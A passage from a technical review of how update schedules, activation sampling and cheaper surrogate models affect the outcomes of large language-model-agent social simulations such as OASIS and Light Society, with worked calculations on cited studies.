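- If only one of them switches, the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and earn 7.6. The cooperators next to it earn only 7. If it gets another turn before its neighbours change, it copies a defector and switches back.

Cooperators can therefore win back ground along the edges only by advancing as a line, which requires simultaneous updates. Defectors at the corners of their own territory touch five cooperators and earn 9.5, while no cooperator can earn more than 9, so defectors can spread from the corners under either schedule.

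The result also depends on the payoffs. If defectors earn 1.7 instead of 1.9 from each cooperator, the defectors on either side of the lone cooperator earn only 6.8, and it keeps cooperating. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May argued in their reply, *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994), that cooperation can survive without simultaneous updates over part of the range of payoffs. Simultaneous updating produced one famous pattern, but cooperation on a grid does not always depend on it.

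In later work on other games, the effect of update timing on cooperation varies. EvoLudo, a website of simulated evolutionary games, covers the snowdrift game, in which each player would rather do all the work than see nobody do it. When players update simultaneously, placing them on a grid lowers cooperation to about 10%, from 30% in a population where anyone can meet anyone. When they update one at a time, the grid raises cooperation. In the traveller's dilemma, where two players each name a sum of money and the lower claim earns a bonus, *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* found very similar results under both schedules. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) finds that taking turns generally makes it harder for cooperation to evolve in repeated games, and notes that earlier research found little difference.

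A schedule between synchronous and asynchronous updating does not necessarily produce a result between theirs. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009) studies such a schedule and reports evidence of a first-order phase transition, in which the outcome jumps instead of changing gradually.

Delay also affects cooperation. When Huberman and Glance updated players one at a time but let them see only out-of-date scores, more cooperation survived with longer delays. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) examines two language-model agents that choose between cooperation and defection at short intervals, with each learning of the other's choice late through a server. According to its title, delay breaks down cooperation in that setting. The results need not conflict, because a pair of agents differs in many ways from a grid of thousands.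 But if slow servers leave agents acting on old information, a builder can't assume that the delay is harmless or predict how it will change the outcome.

Moving all agents in step is sometimes more realistic. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents play a networked prisoner's dilemma that follows an earlier study, with the same networks and number of rounds. Each agent reads its neighbours' choices from the previous round and then makes its own. Simultaneous moves are part of that game, whereas people on a social network post whenever they like.

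### How update order affects language-model agents

Players on Nowak and May's grid follow a rigid rule and will change strategy over a tiny difference in earnings. Language-model agents are less predictable, which might weaken the effect of the schedule. But they can also change their minds abruptly. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them, and found that the agents' answers were stable under low pressure but shifted sharply at a threshold. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed their answers only when more than 70% of their peers disagreed, while those based on GPT-4o-mini did so when only a minority disagreed.

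Agents that give way easily can get stuck in a loop when they update together. Suppose two agents disagree and each adopts the other's opinion. If both update at once, they swap opinions every round and never agree, but if one goes first, they agree after a single turn. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert update one random agent at a time to avoid such artefacts.

This kind of loop could affect the results of *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents. The agents exchanged messages about maths problems or political statements in eight lockstep rounds. In most settings, the most common type of agent never changed its mind, and the second most common switched sides more than twice. El and colleagues note that simultaneous updates can cause oscillations, so the schedule may have produced some of this switching.

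They also ran a version in which GPT-4o-mini agents updated at random times, and describe the results as similar. But for that version they report how well their mathematical model predicts opinions, not how many agents kept switching. By their figures, a forecast that every agent would keep its initial opinion on the political statements was right 73.2% of the time when agents updated in lockstep and 78.3% when they updated at random times. Opinions therefore seem to have moved less with random updates. However, agents in that version got four turns on average instead of eight, which could explain the whole gap.

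Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, provide a more direct comparison. In their simulation, 12 agents based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, estimate the probability that a claim about a fictional university campus is true. Over six rounds, each agent sees its own last estimate and those of its neighbours. In the second round, an official source reaches the three best-connected agents, three random agents or nobody. Imel and Qi ran every combination under three schedules, for a total of 1,728 runs:

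- All agents update at once.
- Agents update one after another, in an order that stays the same throughout the run.
- Agents update one after another, in a new random order each round.

Imel and Qi mainly asked whether informing the best-connected agents works better than informing random ones, and whether the answer depends on the schedule. They measured success by how much lower the agents' squared error was at the end. Informing the best-connected agents had an advantage of 0.0063 in lockstep, 0.0109 in the fixed order and 0.0048 in the random order. The difference between lockstep and the random order was 0.0015, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0093 to 0.0132, so there is no clear sign that the schedule mattered. Imel and Qi add that their test does not establish that the schedules are equivalent. It is also a weak test of whether a schedule can distort a finding, because none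 of the three advantages was clearly different from zero.

The spread of opinions did differ. When the source went to the best-connected agents, the variance of the final estimates was 0.0049 in lockstep and 0.0024 in the fixed order. Both are small, with standard deviations of about 7 and 5 percentage points, but the lockstep variance is about twice the other. That difference matters for studies of polarisation or consensus, which measure the spread of opinions.

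This is probably because news travels further per round when agents take turns. A neighbour can read an estimate, update its own and influence the next agent before the round ends, whereas in lockstep an estimate can influence only direct neighbours in one round. With thousands of agents in a fixed order, a post could pass through hundreds of them in one time step simply because of their place in the list.

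Taking turns is also the least efficient schedule for GPUs. At one second per call, 30,000 agents acting one after another would need over eight hours for each time step, compared with about four minutes for AgentSociety's parallel rounds. The idea behind Xie and colleagues' scheduler can shorten the run. If two agents aren't neighbours in the network and don't share a feed, neither reads what the other has just written, so the program can update them in parallel and get the same result as if they had taken turns. This doesn't work with a global feed, so the builder has to choose between a slow run and an artificial clock that makes agents move in step.

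## What changes when only a few agents act at each step?

The schedules compared so far give every agent a turn in each time step. Activation sampling instead chooses at random which agents act, so most agents skip most steps. If each agent has a 1% chance of acting, a step needs about a hundredth as many model calls.

Activating fewer agents at each step reduces computation and can make a simulation more realistic, since people don't check social media every three minutes. But the activation rate also affects how many agents see a post before it drops out of view, which can determine whether anything spreads.

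### How OASIS decides who wakes

To recreate real cascades on X, Yang and colleagues calculated each agent's 24 hourly probabilities from users' posting records:

probability for a user in a given hour = the user's posting frequency in that hour ÷ the busiest user's posting frequency in that hour

At each three-minute step, the program activates each agent with that agent's probability for the current hour. If the busiest user in the group averages two posts between 8 and 9 pm and another user averages one, their agents' probabilities for that hour are 1 and 0.5. An hour has 20 steps, so the program activates the first agent 20 times and the second about 10 times.

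The probabilities therefore show which users are more active than others, but not how often anyone posts. They also don't capture how the group's overall activity changes over the day. If everyone posts a tenth as much at 4 am as at 8 pm, the two hours get the same probabilities, because the busiest user in each hour always gets 1. This matters little in the cascade experiments, which cover at most 150 simulated minutes, but it would distort a run of several days. The probabilities are also based on few records, because Yang and colleagues limited the cost of data by collecting posts from only a few hours of each of the three days before a cascade began.

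Yang and colleagues tested the time engine by setting every activation probability to 1, so that all agents were active at every step. They reran 28 of their 198 cascades, chosen at random but covering all nine topic categories, and compared the simulated spread with the real one minute by minute. The match was worse than when only some agents were active at each step. They attribute this to agents acting too often. Activating fewer agents also takes less computation.

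The test doesn't show which feature of the probabilities helped. Setting them all to 1 both raises average activity and removes the differences between agents and between hours. A third version, with the same moderate probability for every agent, would have separated the two effects.

Lower activation may also help because language-model agents act so often once awake. In the Reddit experiment with 10,000 agents, each agent had a 0.1 chance of waking at each step, so about 1,000 were awake per step. They wrote 1,393 new comments per step, or about 1.4 each, whereas few people comment every time they open Reddit. An agent that wakes once and reposts leaves the same visible activity as a person who looks at X twenty times and reposts once. The activation rate may therefore partly correct for the model's behaviour, and a builder who switches to a model that acts less often would have to choose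 a new rate.

### A million agents for three simulated hours

The largest OASIS run had 196 core agents, based on real users with many followers, and one million ordinary agents with generated profiles. At each step, a core agent was activated with probability 0.1 and an ordinary agent with probability 0.01. The run covered 60 steps, or three simulated hours, and took up to a week on 24 A100 GPUs.

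An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of waking at each of the 60 steps, so it woke 0.6 times on average and had about a 55% chance (0.99^60) of never waking.

| Times an ordinary agent woke | Share of agents | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.7% | 547,000 |
| Once | 33.2% | 332,000 |
| Twice or more | 12.1% | 121,000 |

The simulation activated each core agent six times on average, and nearly all of them at least once. The run had about 601,000 activations, whereas activating every agent at every step would have required 60 million. If activations took as long as they did in the actual run, 60 million of them could have taken almost two years.

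Activation rates also change how OASIS's timings compare with AgentSociety's. The 10,000-agent Reddit run used 0.36 GPU-seconds per agent per step, but only a tenth of the agents were active at each step. Each activation therefore took about 3.6 GPU-seconds, about 18 times as much as a decision in AgentSociety.

With enough steps, a 1% activation rate lets far more than half the population act at least once. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) also uses three-minute steps and 1% activation, with about five agents active at a time, but runs for a full day, or 480 steps. Its agents act 4.8 times on average, and fewer than 1% never act. Judging how much a population took part therefore requires multiplying the activation rate by the number of steps.

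### What the million-agent run can show

Yang and colleagues used the run to compare true and false news. They wrote a false counterpart to each of four true news stories, on health, technology, entertainment and education. One true post reported that Amazon was expanding drone delivery in some cities, and its counterpart claimed that Amazon would get rid of all its delivery drivers within two years. The same core agent posted both versions of every story, so the author's reach could not explain a difference between them.

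For all four stories, the agents wrote more posts related to the false version than to the true one. The number of posts rose quickly, then fell as other topics took over, but activity around the false versions stayed higher later in the run.

This result depends heavily on how the researchers counted related posts. They compared each of the agents' 733,824 posts with the eight original posts using TF-IDF, which scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. A score above 0.2 counted as related. All four false posts ended in hashtags, such as #Automation and #Future, and none of the true ones had any. A post could therefore pass the threshold because an agent copied a hashtag, or because it wrote about the future of automation without having seen the story. The method also doesn't distinguish posts that repeat a claim from posts that reject it.

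The false posts were also more dramatic. A company abolishing its drivers gives people more to talk about than a delivery scheme in select cities, whether or not the claim is true. To isolate the effect of falsehood, the experiment would need dramatic true stories and dull false ones, all written in the same format.

Even with better texts, a run like this could reveal mainly first reactions. An ordinary agent would wake once every 100 steps on average, or every five simulated hours, which is longer than the whole run. As a result, about 88% of ordinary agents woke at most once. An agent that wakes once can read a post and respond to it, but it can't see the replies, read a correction or change its mind later.

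On a real platform, many of the people who post nothing in three hours still read. The 547,000 OASIS agents that were never activated read nothing, so they couldn't be persuaded of anything. This may not matter if the outcome is the number of posts, but a study of beliefs would be missing more than half the population.

Activated agents posted often, averaging 1.2 posts per activation, even though many of their other options, such as liking or following, don't create a post. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues' list of actions for this run doesn't include doing nothing.

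Random activation also makes runs differ, because different agents act at different times in each one. Yang and colleagues repeated two of their small cascades ten times each. The cascade with no competing posts gave stable results. In the other, 33 unrelated posts competed for attention, and the runs diverged, with only six ending close together. The million-agent simulation had hundreds of thousands of competing posts, and they report a single run.

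The run shows that the software can handle a million agents at this level of activity. It also suggests that agents based on a small Llama model, given these eight texts, wrote more text resembling the false ones than the others. The run is weak evidence about how misinformation spreads among people.

### When a lower rate only slows the clock

If only agents' actions change a simulated world, and every agent has the same chance of acting at each step, lowering that chance from 0.1 to 0.01 spreads the same kind of events over ten times as many steps. A run of 600 steps at 0.01 should therefore give much the same result as a run of 60 steps at 0.1, apart from any effects of several agents acting in the same step.

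That longer run would also cost the same, since it has the same number of activations. Activation sampling saves money only if there are fewer activations in total. If the lower rate only makes the society develop more slowly, a cheap run of 60 steps shows an early stage of what the expensive run would have shown.

In most simulations, though, something else keeps moving while the agents sleep. Posts age, for example. In OASIS's recommendation system for X, the recency factor in a post's score is:

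recency = ln((271.8 − age of the post) ÷ 100)

A new post has a recency factor of 1. Yang and colleagues do not give the unit for a post's age. If it is minutes, the factor and the post's whole score fall to zero after 172 minutes, or 57 steps. By then, 44% of agents would have been activated at least once at a rate of 0.01, compared with nearly all of them at 0.1. If the unit is steps, the factor falls by only a quarter during the million-agent run and has much less influence.

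In the Reddit ranking formula that OASIS uses, a post with ten net upvotes ranks level with a post that has one but is 12.5 hours newer. If agents act a tenth as often, a post that would have had ten net upvotes may have only one, and it loses that advantage over newer posts. The feed then favours newer posts over popular ones, even though the formula is unchanged.

Scheduled events cause a similar problem. In one of the Reddit experiments on herd behaviour, Yang and colleagues had a controlled account publish 200 posts per step for 40 steps, or 8,000 posts. With 3,600 agents, an activation rate of 0.1 and one recommended post read per activation, there were about 14,400 readings, or 1.8 per post. At a rate of 0.01, the average would have been 0.18 readings per post. Most posts would have kept their initial votes, and the experiment would have found no herd behaviour because too few agents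 had read each post.

### A cascade on either side of the threshold

A small calculation illustrates how much the rate can matter. Suppose that each post appears in the feeds of 200 agents and stays there for 10 steps. An agent that wakes in that time sees the post and decides once whether to repost it, with a 5% chance of doing so. The expected number of reposts is:

reposts per post = 200 × 0.05 × (1 − (1 − activation rate)^10)

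The last part is the chance that an agent wakes at least once during the 10 steps.

| Activation rate | Steps in the feed | Agents who see the post | Reposts per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 19 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 127 | 6.3 |

If every repost reaches another 200 agents, the number of reposts per post works like the number of new infections per case in an epidemic. A cascade eventually dies out if this number is below 1, but can grow until it runs out of new agents to reach if the number is above 1.

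At a rate of 0.01, the average cascade ends after about 23 posts, including the original. At 0.1, a cascade almost always takes off. The agents have the same 5% chance of reposting in both cases, but a researcher who ran only the lower rate, which takes less compute, might conclude that the message was unconvincing, while one who ran only the higher rate might conclude that it was highly contagious.

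The tipping point is a rate of about 0.0105. Near it, a small change in the rate greatly changes the average cascade size, which rises from about 7 posts at a rate of 0.009 to about 23 at 0.01. A builder who picks 0.01 because it is a round number would have no reason to suspect this sensitivity.

In the last row of the table, the post stays in the feed for ten times as many steps, and the outcome is almost the same as when the activation rate is ten times higher. In that case, the lower rate only makes the same process take more steps. So if a builder lowers the activation rate to simulate a slower society, the lifetime of posts, the intervals between scheduled events and the length of the run should all increase in proportion. This preserves the result but no longer saves computation.

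The calculation also helps explain why waking everyone can be unrealistic. It assumes each agent decides only once about each post. If an agent instead reconsiders every time it wakes, with a fresh 5% chance of reposting, a rate of 0.01 still gives about one repost per post, but a rate of 1 gives 80 reposts per post instead of 10.

### Different rates for core agents

In the million-agent run, core agents woke ten times as often as ordinary ones. If a post stays visible for 10 steps, a core agent has a 65% chance of waking in time to see it and an ordinary agent has less than 10%. News is therefore nearly seven times as likely to reach a given core agent, and whatever a core agent passes on goes to a large audience. The starting network links ordinary agents to core agents who share one of their interests. If the nine interests were equally popular, each core agent would begin with roughly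 20,000 to 40,000 followers. (The range is wide because Yang and colleagues give the chance of following as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another.)

Popular accounts are probably more active than most, so unequal rates are reasonable. But Yang and colleagues cite no measurement to support the ten-to-one ratio, which affects how much of the conversation a few accounts control.

The ratio can also change by accident. Ordinary agents account for 99.8% of activations, so a builder who needs to save money will lower their rate and may leave the core agents' rate unchanged. Halving the ordinary rate to 0.005 cuts the number of calls almost in half but makes core agents 20 times as active as ordinary ones. The society then depends more on its core agents, and a longer run would not correct this because the ratio would stay at 20.

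### An experiment that varies the rate

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues varied only the activation rate. They simulated 100 agents discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent kept one of five stances throughout, from strong opposition to strong support. An active agent saw up to five recent posts from its neighbours in the network and could post, repost, reply or stay silent.

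They compared rates of 0.3 and 0.5 over 15 rounds, with 30 pairs of runs for each of four language models. In each pair, both runs used the same random seed. They then measured how much agents interacted with others of the same stance, in two ways:

- Stance assortativity is 0 if agents interact across stances as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they interact only with their own side.
- The same-group ratio is the share of all reposts and replies that go to someone with the same stance.

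| Model | Assortativity at 0.5 compared with 0.3 | Same-group ratio, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.068 | +3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.103 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.108 | +6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.107 | +7.0 |

With every model, the society looked more like an echo chamber when more agents were active in each round, and all eight differences were statistically significant. One likely reason is that an agent has more posts to choose from, and so a better chance of finding one from its own side. An agent has eight neighbours on average, so about 2.4 of them are active in a round at the lower rate and 4 at the higher one.

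The design does not show whether the higher activation rate changed how the society developed or only sped it up. Ye and colleagues compare the two rates at the same round, but by round 15 agents had averaged 7.5 activations at the higher rate and 4.5 at the lower one, and both outcome measures accumulate over the run. Comparing round 9 at the higher rate with round 15 at the lower one would match the number of activations.

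The activation rate changed the strength of the pattern, but the researchers had set no threshold for what counts as an echo chamber, so they call the claim that one formed "inconclusive". They also treat the rate as a technical choice with no counterpart in the society they are modelling. That is debatable, because real people check their feeds at some rate, and platforms work hard to change it. If the activation rate stands for something real, someone building a simulation can measure it instead of guessing.

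Their two rates are also far above the 1% used in the largest runs. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* holds its rate at 1% in all conditions, so differences between them cannot come from different amounts of activity. It doesn't test whether the same differences would appear at 5%.

### Waking agents when something happens

If agents are chosen at random, one that has just received an urgent question is no more likely to wake than one with an empty inbox. In event-triggered activation, the program instead wakes an agent when something specific happens, such as a message arriving or a timer running out.

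*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) uses timers to schedule agents' activity in a simulated election campaign. Each agent gets a random time for its first login. The program repeatedly finds the agents whose next activity is due, gives them an updated feed and collects their responses. Because activity is unsettled while agents log in for the first time, a warm-up period precedes any experimental treatment.

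Activating agents when they receive a message makes conversation possible, since a reply can follow within a step or two instead of after 100. It also makes the number of activations harder to predict. If each message gets a reply with probability 0.5, an exchange averages two messages, counting the first. At 0.9 the average is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Agreeable agents that reply to almost every message can therefore use up a budget on pleasantries. With random activation, the builder sets the average number of activations in advance, and it stays the same however many messages the agents send.

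Replies can make the volume of activity hard to control even when the program limits which agents act. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated technology forum that activates some of its agents each day. The settings can reproduce the real ratio of comments to posts, but the number of comments doesn't rise in proportion to the settings, because replies attract more replies. The forum also removes the agents that have been inactive longest. If the program activates agents only rarely, chance will help determine which ones it removes.

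### Four wake-up rules on real email

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of waking agents, using real email records as the benchmark. One set came from 149 people at the energy company Enron, and another from 1,104 participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. When an agent woke, it read its waiting messages and could reply, start a new conversation or do nothing.

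At first, every agent woke every three hours. Message traffic died out as the simulation went on, because agents replied to messages but stopped starting conversations. Waking them every hour or every five hours gave similar results. The agents lacked topics to write about. On simulated social media, a recommendation system keeps supplying new posts, which may hide this weakness.

Miao and colleagues kept the network going by having 5 to 10% of the accounts send their real historical messages at the scheduled times, but the other agents then wrote too much. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too responsive.

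They then tested four wake-up rules. The table gives the errors on the Enron data, where lower is better and each column has its own scale.

| Wake-up rule | Daily rhythm | Weekend drop | Number of contacts | Two-way ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at fixed intervals | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| The model chooses when to check email next | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Hourly probabilities, as in OASIS | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
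| Hawkes process | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The hourly probabilities reproduced the daily rhythm fairly well but failed badly at weekends, because the same 24 probabilities apply to every day of the week. They also treat each hour separately, so they miss the bursts in which people send several emails in quick succession.

A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. In this version, an agent's chance of waking at a given moment depends on:

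waking rate = usual rate for this hour of the week + the sum, over the agent's earlier events, of α × β × e^(−β × time since the event)

The usual rate has 168 values, one for each hour of the week. Every event raises the rate by α × β, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. A larger α means longer bursts. The researchers based β on the typical gap between emails and estimated α and the usual rates from each person's past emails.

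The rule had the lowest error on all four measures. The last two columns are the most relevant to collective outcomes because they concern who is connected to whom. The timing of wake-ups changed both how much agents wrote and the shape of the network they formed. For example, waking everyone at fixed intervals made them write far too many messages.

In this version, an agent's own activity raises its chance of becoming active again, but messages from others do not. Miao and colleagues found that this worked well enough for email, where people often answer hours later. It would work less well for a fast-moving argument on social media.

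Some of the success also comes from the statistics alone. A Hawkes process with no language model had a lower error than the language-model agents on the number of contacts (0.16 against 0.25) and on two-way ties (0.09 against 0.11). The agents did better on short sequences of emails among a few people, with an error of 0.27 against 0.33 for patterns of three emails within a day. When builders fit the wake-up rule to real records, they put the realistic daily rhythm or weekend lull into the simulation themselves, so it isn't evidence that the agents behave like people.

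## What changes when most agents run on cheaper models or rules?

Builders can save money by waking fewer agents, which reduces the number of decisions, or by making each decision cheaper. Some run every agent on one small model. Others train a surrogate to imitate a larger model, send only some decisions to the better model, or use the language model for core agents and equations for the rest.

A cheaper model or set of rules can get nearly every individual decision right and still produce a different simulated society, because the same small bias repeats across thousands of agents and builds up over many steps.

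### One small model for everyone

OASIS runs all its agents on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). AgentSociety's throughput test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size. When all agents run on a single model, they share its tendencies, and any difference between two agents must come from their profiles, memories and surroundings, or from chance.

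How well a small model does depends partly on what the rest of the simulator provides. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents on the Qwen model could reproduce the movements and intentions of 169 Beijing residents. In one version, a simulated city supplied the agents with a list of places, their distances and the travel times. In the other, the language model had to generate this information itself. The table shows the errors for both versions and for Act2Loc, a travel model that combines machine learning with fixed mechanisms.

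| Method | Range of movement | Places per day | Intentions per day | Order of intentions | Time per intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.427 | 0.129 | 0.158 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Language model with simulated city | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
| Act2Loc | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.131 | 0.391 | 0.040 |

The small model was poor at geography and good at deciding what a person would do next. Act2Loc almost matched it on movement but had four times the small model's error on the order of intentions. The test included no larger language model and measured individual routines, not a collective outcome.

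### Swapping one model for another

Yang and colleagues compared models on a collective outcome. They reran the 28 real cascades from their test of activation rates with three open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and the larger InternLM2-chat-20b. They plotted the three errors but did not discuss them.

This comparison can help a builder choose among those three models, but it can't show what OASIS loses by using a small model, because none of the three was among the most capable models of 2024. The error measure also doesn't show whether the simulated society shares too little or too much. If 100 people really shared a post, a model that produces 70 shares gets the same error as one that produces 130.

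Even two models of the same size can produce different group behaviour. Yang and colleagues had 196 agents discuss whether a writer called Halen should risk attempting a great novel or keep writing ordinary ones. They prompted the agents to start with conservative views, and compared the standard Llama-3-8B with an "uncensored" version without its safety guardrails. Every ten steps of the 80-step discussion, they asked each agent for its advice to Halen, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was more conservative than the agent's first one.

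Advice became more conservative with both models, but more so with the uncensored one, which tended to use phrases such as "always better". Part of the difference may be in tone, since a judge that compares texts could rate a blunter sentence as a more extreme opinion. The test also used only one dilemma, and all the agents started on the same side. Still, the two versions cost the same to run, so price and size alone don't reliably predict how a model will behave in a group.

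Changing the model can also shift the average without changing who differs from whom. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator called Light Society. In one experiment, agents with profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's attitudes, played a trust game. One agent has $10 and decides how much to send to another. The recipient gets triple that amount and decides how much to return.

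Agents with more education or a higher social class sent more money, whether they used Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4.1 nano, but agents using GPT-4.1 nano generally sent less. Every dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total, so if agents sent an average of $5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $3 with GPT-4.1 nano, the average pair would gain $10 with the first model and $6 with the second. Switching models might therefore not affect a study's findings about which groups are more trusting, but it would change its findings about how rich the society becomes.

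In both this experiment and Ye and colleagues' test of activation rates, the direction of a difference was more consistent across models than its size.

### Tasks that a weaker model cannot finish

Sometimes a weaker model fails at a task altogether. *Project Sid* measures an agent's progress in Minecraft by how many different items it collects. With the full agent design and GPT-4o, agents averaged 17 items after 30 minutes and the best collected 30 to 40, which older models could not match.

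Minecraft is demanding because later items depend on earlier ones. An agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine gold, a stone pickaxe to mine the iron, and a furnace and coal to smelt it. If a chain has eight steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the chain 66% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes it only 17% of the time. A modest loss of ability could therefore leave a simulated village with almost no gold, and a researcher might conclude that its trade or division of labour had failed for social reasons.

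The agents started too far apart to interact, so the test showed what individuals could do with each model but didn't show how the group would change. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result doesn't mean that a cheap model from 2026 would fail.

Errors can also accumulate when no long task is involved. *Project Sid* gives the example of an agent that claims to be eating a bagel when it is not. The claim goes into the agent's later prompts, so the agent may stop looking for food, and the claim can mislead other agents in the same way. If 1% of decisions contained an error of this kind, an agent making 288 decisions a day would have a 6% chance of a day without one. At 0.1%, the chance would be 75%.

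### How Light Society replaces the model with a table

Light Society's largest run had one billion agents but made no calls to a language model. Guan and colleagues had distilled the model's behaviour into a small neural network beforehand and stored that network's outputs in a table.

They could do this because the agents had only one kind of decision to make. Each agent agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral about a statement, such as the claim that AI automation will lead to mass unemployment. The 200 million best-connected agents were influencers, and the other 800 million were influencees. In each of 100 rounds, a random 1% of influencers tried to persuade all the influencees linked to them. The program only had to determine what each influencee thought afterwards.

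The distillation went as follows:

1. The researchers drew about 400,000 combinations of two survey profiles and two opinions for each topic. They gave each combination to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the teacher, which generated the influencee's new opinion.
2. For the simulation itself, they used a fixed set of 10,000 profiles and converted each one into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning.
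3. They trained a small network on the teacher's answers. Its input is the two profiles and the two opinions, 6,150 numbers in all, and its output is a probability for each of the three possible new opinions.
4. They ran the network on every combination of two profiles and two opinions (10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3, or 900 million) and stored a new opinion for each.
5. During the simulation, the program looked up the answer in this table.

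The layer sizes that Guan and colleagues report imply a network of about 3.3 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the model in AgentSociety's throughput test. Even that network doesn't run during the simulation. At one byte per answer, the full table of answers would take up less than a gigabyte.

The savings are large. The billion agents have about three billion links between them, and each influencer acts once on average in 100 rounds, so the run contains at most about three billion interactions. With prompts as short as AgentSociety's, three billion calls to GPT-6 Luna would cost about $200,000, compared with about $26 for 400,000 calls. Light Society's prompts include two full profiles, which would raise both figures.

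The saving depends on extrapolating almost all the answers. The teacher supplied answers for at most one in 2,250 of the combinations in the table, and the surrogate predicted the rest.

### How closely the surrogate follows the language model

To test the surrogate, Guan and colleagues built a smaller network of 10,000 agents. They varied the share of interactions that the surrogate handled from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, and the language model handled the rest. This is a good design because it changes only the source of the decisions and measures opinions across the whole population.

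They describe the five sets of opinion curves as qualitatively consistent, with changes in the same direction and of similar size. The number of influencees who agreed also had nearly identical turning points. This supports using the surrogate for this question, but a measured gap that was small compared with the variation between replicates would be stronger evidence. The baseline is also Gemini 2.0 Flash rather than people, so a perfect surrogate would reproduce Gemini's mistakes.

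The direction of the opinion shift may also be easy to get right in this kind of experiment. When half the influencers agreed and half were neutral, the population moved towards agreement. Influence runs only from influencers to influencees, so the influencers never change their minds and influencees never hear from each other. Nobody in that run hears the opposite view. Even a crude surrogate would probably produce a shift towards agreement, so a better test would measure the size of the shift or how opinions differ between groups.

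### Accurate decisions, wrong society

Guan and colleagues found that a surrogate's accuracy on single decisions did not reliably indicate its quality. They trained five kinds: two on survey answers such as age and education, two on numerical representations of profiles, and a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the text itself. Versions with similar accuracy could differ several-fold in how far their overall behaviour was from the teacher's.

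For example, suppose the teacher changes an influencee's opinion in 10% of interactions. A surrogate that never changes anyone's opinion would match the teacher 90% of the time, but every agent in its society would keep its initial opinion.

The researchers therefore looked at a second number, the change-rate gap:

change-rate gap = |share of interactions in which the surrogate changes an opinion − the same share for the teacher|

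They shortlisted the versions with the highest accuracy scores and chose the one with the smallest gap. This rules out the frozen society, but it can miss a bias in direction. Suppose there are only two opinions, and agents switch with these probabilities at each interaction:

| | Disagree to agree | Agree to disagree | Change rate in an evenly split test | Share who agree in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
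| Teacher | 6% | 4% | 5% | 60% |
| Surrogate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The change-rate gap is zero and each switching probability is off by one percentage point, but the teacher's society ends up with a clear majority while the surrogate's is evenly divided. The long-run share is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, so it is sensitive to small errors when agents rarely change their minds. Guan and colleagues also ran simulations for 5,000 rounds, until opinions settled into a stable balance. Builders who want to use that kind of result should compare each type of switch separately, as well as the total.

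### Less variety and more shared mistakes

A surrogate can reproduce the average response and still remove the less common ones. If the teacher would make an influencee neutral 60% of the time and agree 40% of the time, a table with one answer per combination makes the influencee neutral every time. In the billion-agent run, about 100,000 agents share each profile, and those who hold the same opinion all react identically to the same kind of influencer.

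Losing a few atypical agents can change what the whole group does. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described 100 people who might join a riot. One person will start it alone, another joins once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up joining. If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the riot stops at a single person, although the average threshold has risen by only 0.01. A cheap model that makes every agent a little more typical could prevent such a cascade from starting.

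Larger populations don't correct mistakes that agents share. Suppose each agent's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average is typically off by only 0.3 points with 1,000 agents and 0.01 with a million. But if any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically off by about 4.5 points with either 1,000 or a million agents. Agents on the same model are likely to have correlated errors, so a large simulation can give a very stable but wrong answer.

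Small models may also fail to follow their assigned personas. In OASIS, the prompt lists the possible actions, then gives the agent's self-description, and finally specifies a strict machine-readable format for the answer. A weak model could satisfy the format while largely ignoring the description. If that happened often, agents with different profiles would drift towards the model's default personality, and the society would look more united than its profiles imply.

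Every input to Light Society's surrogate includes the agent's profile, so the profile can't be lost as the simulation runs. But the input contains nothing else about the agent's past, so the surrogate treats an influencee who has already resisted the same argument five times like one who is hearing it for the first time. The input also leaves out the argument itself and includes only who is making it and which side they are on.

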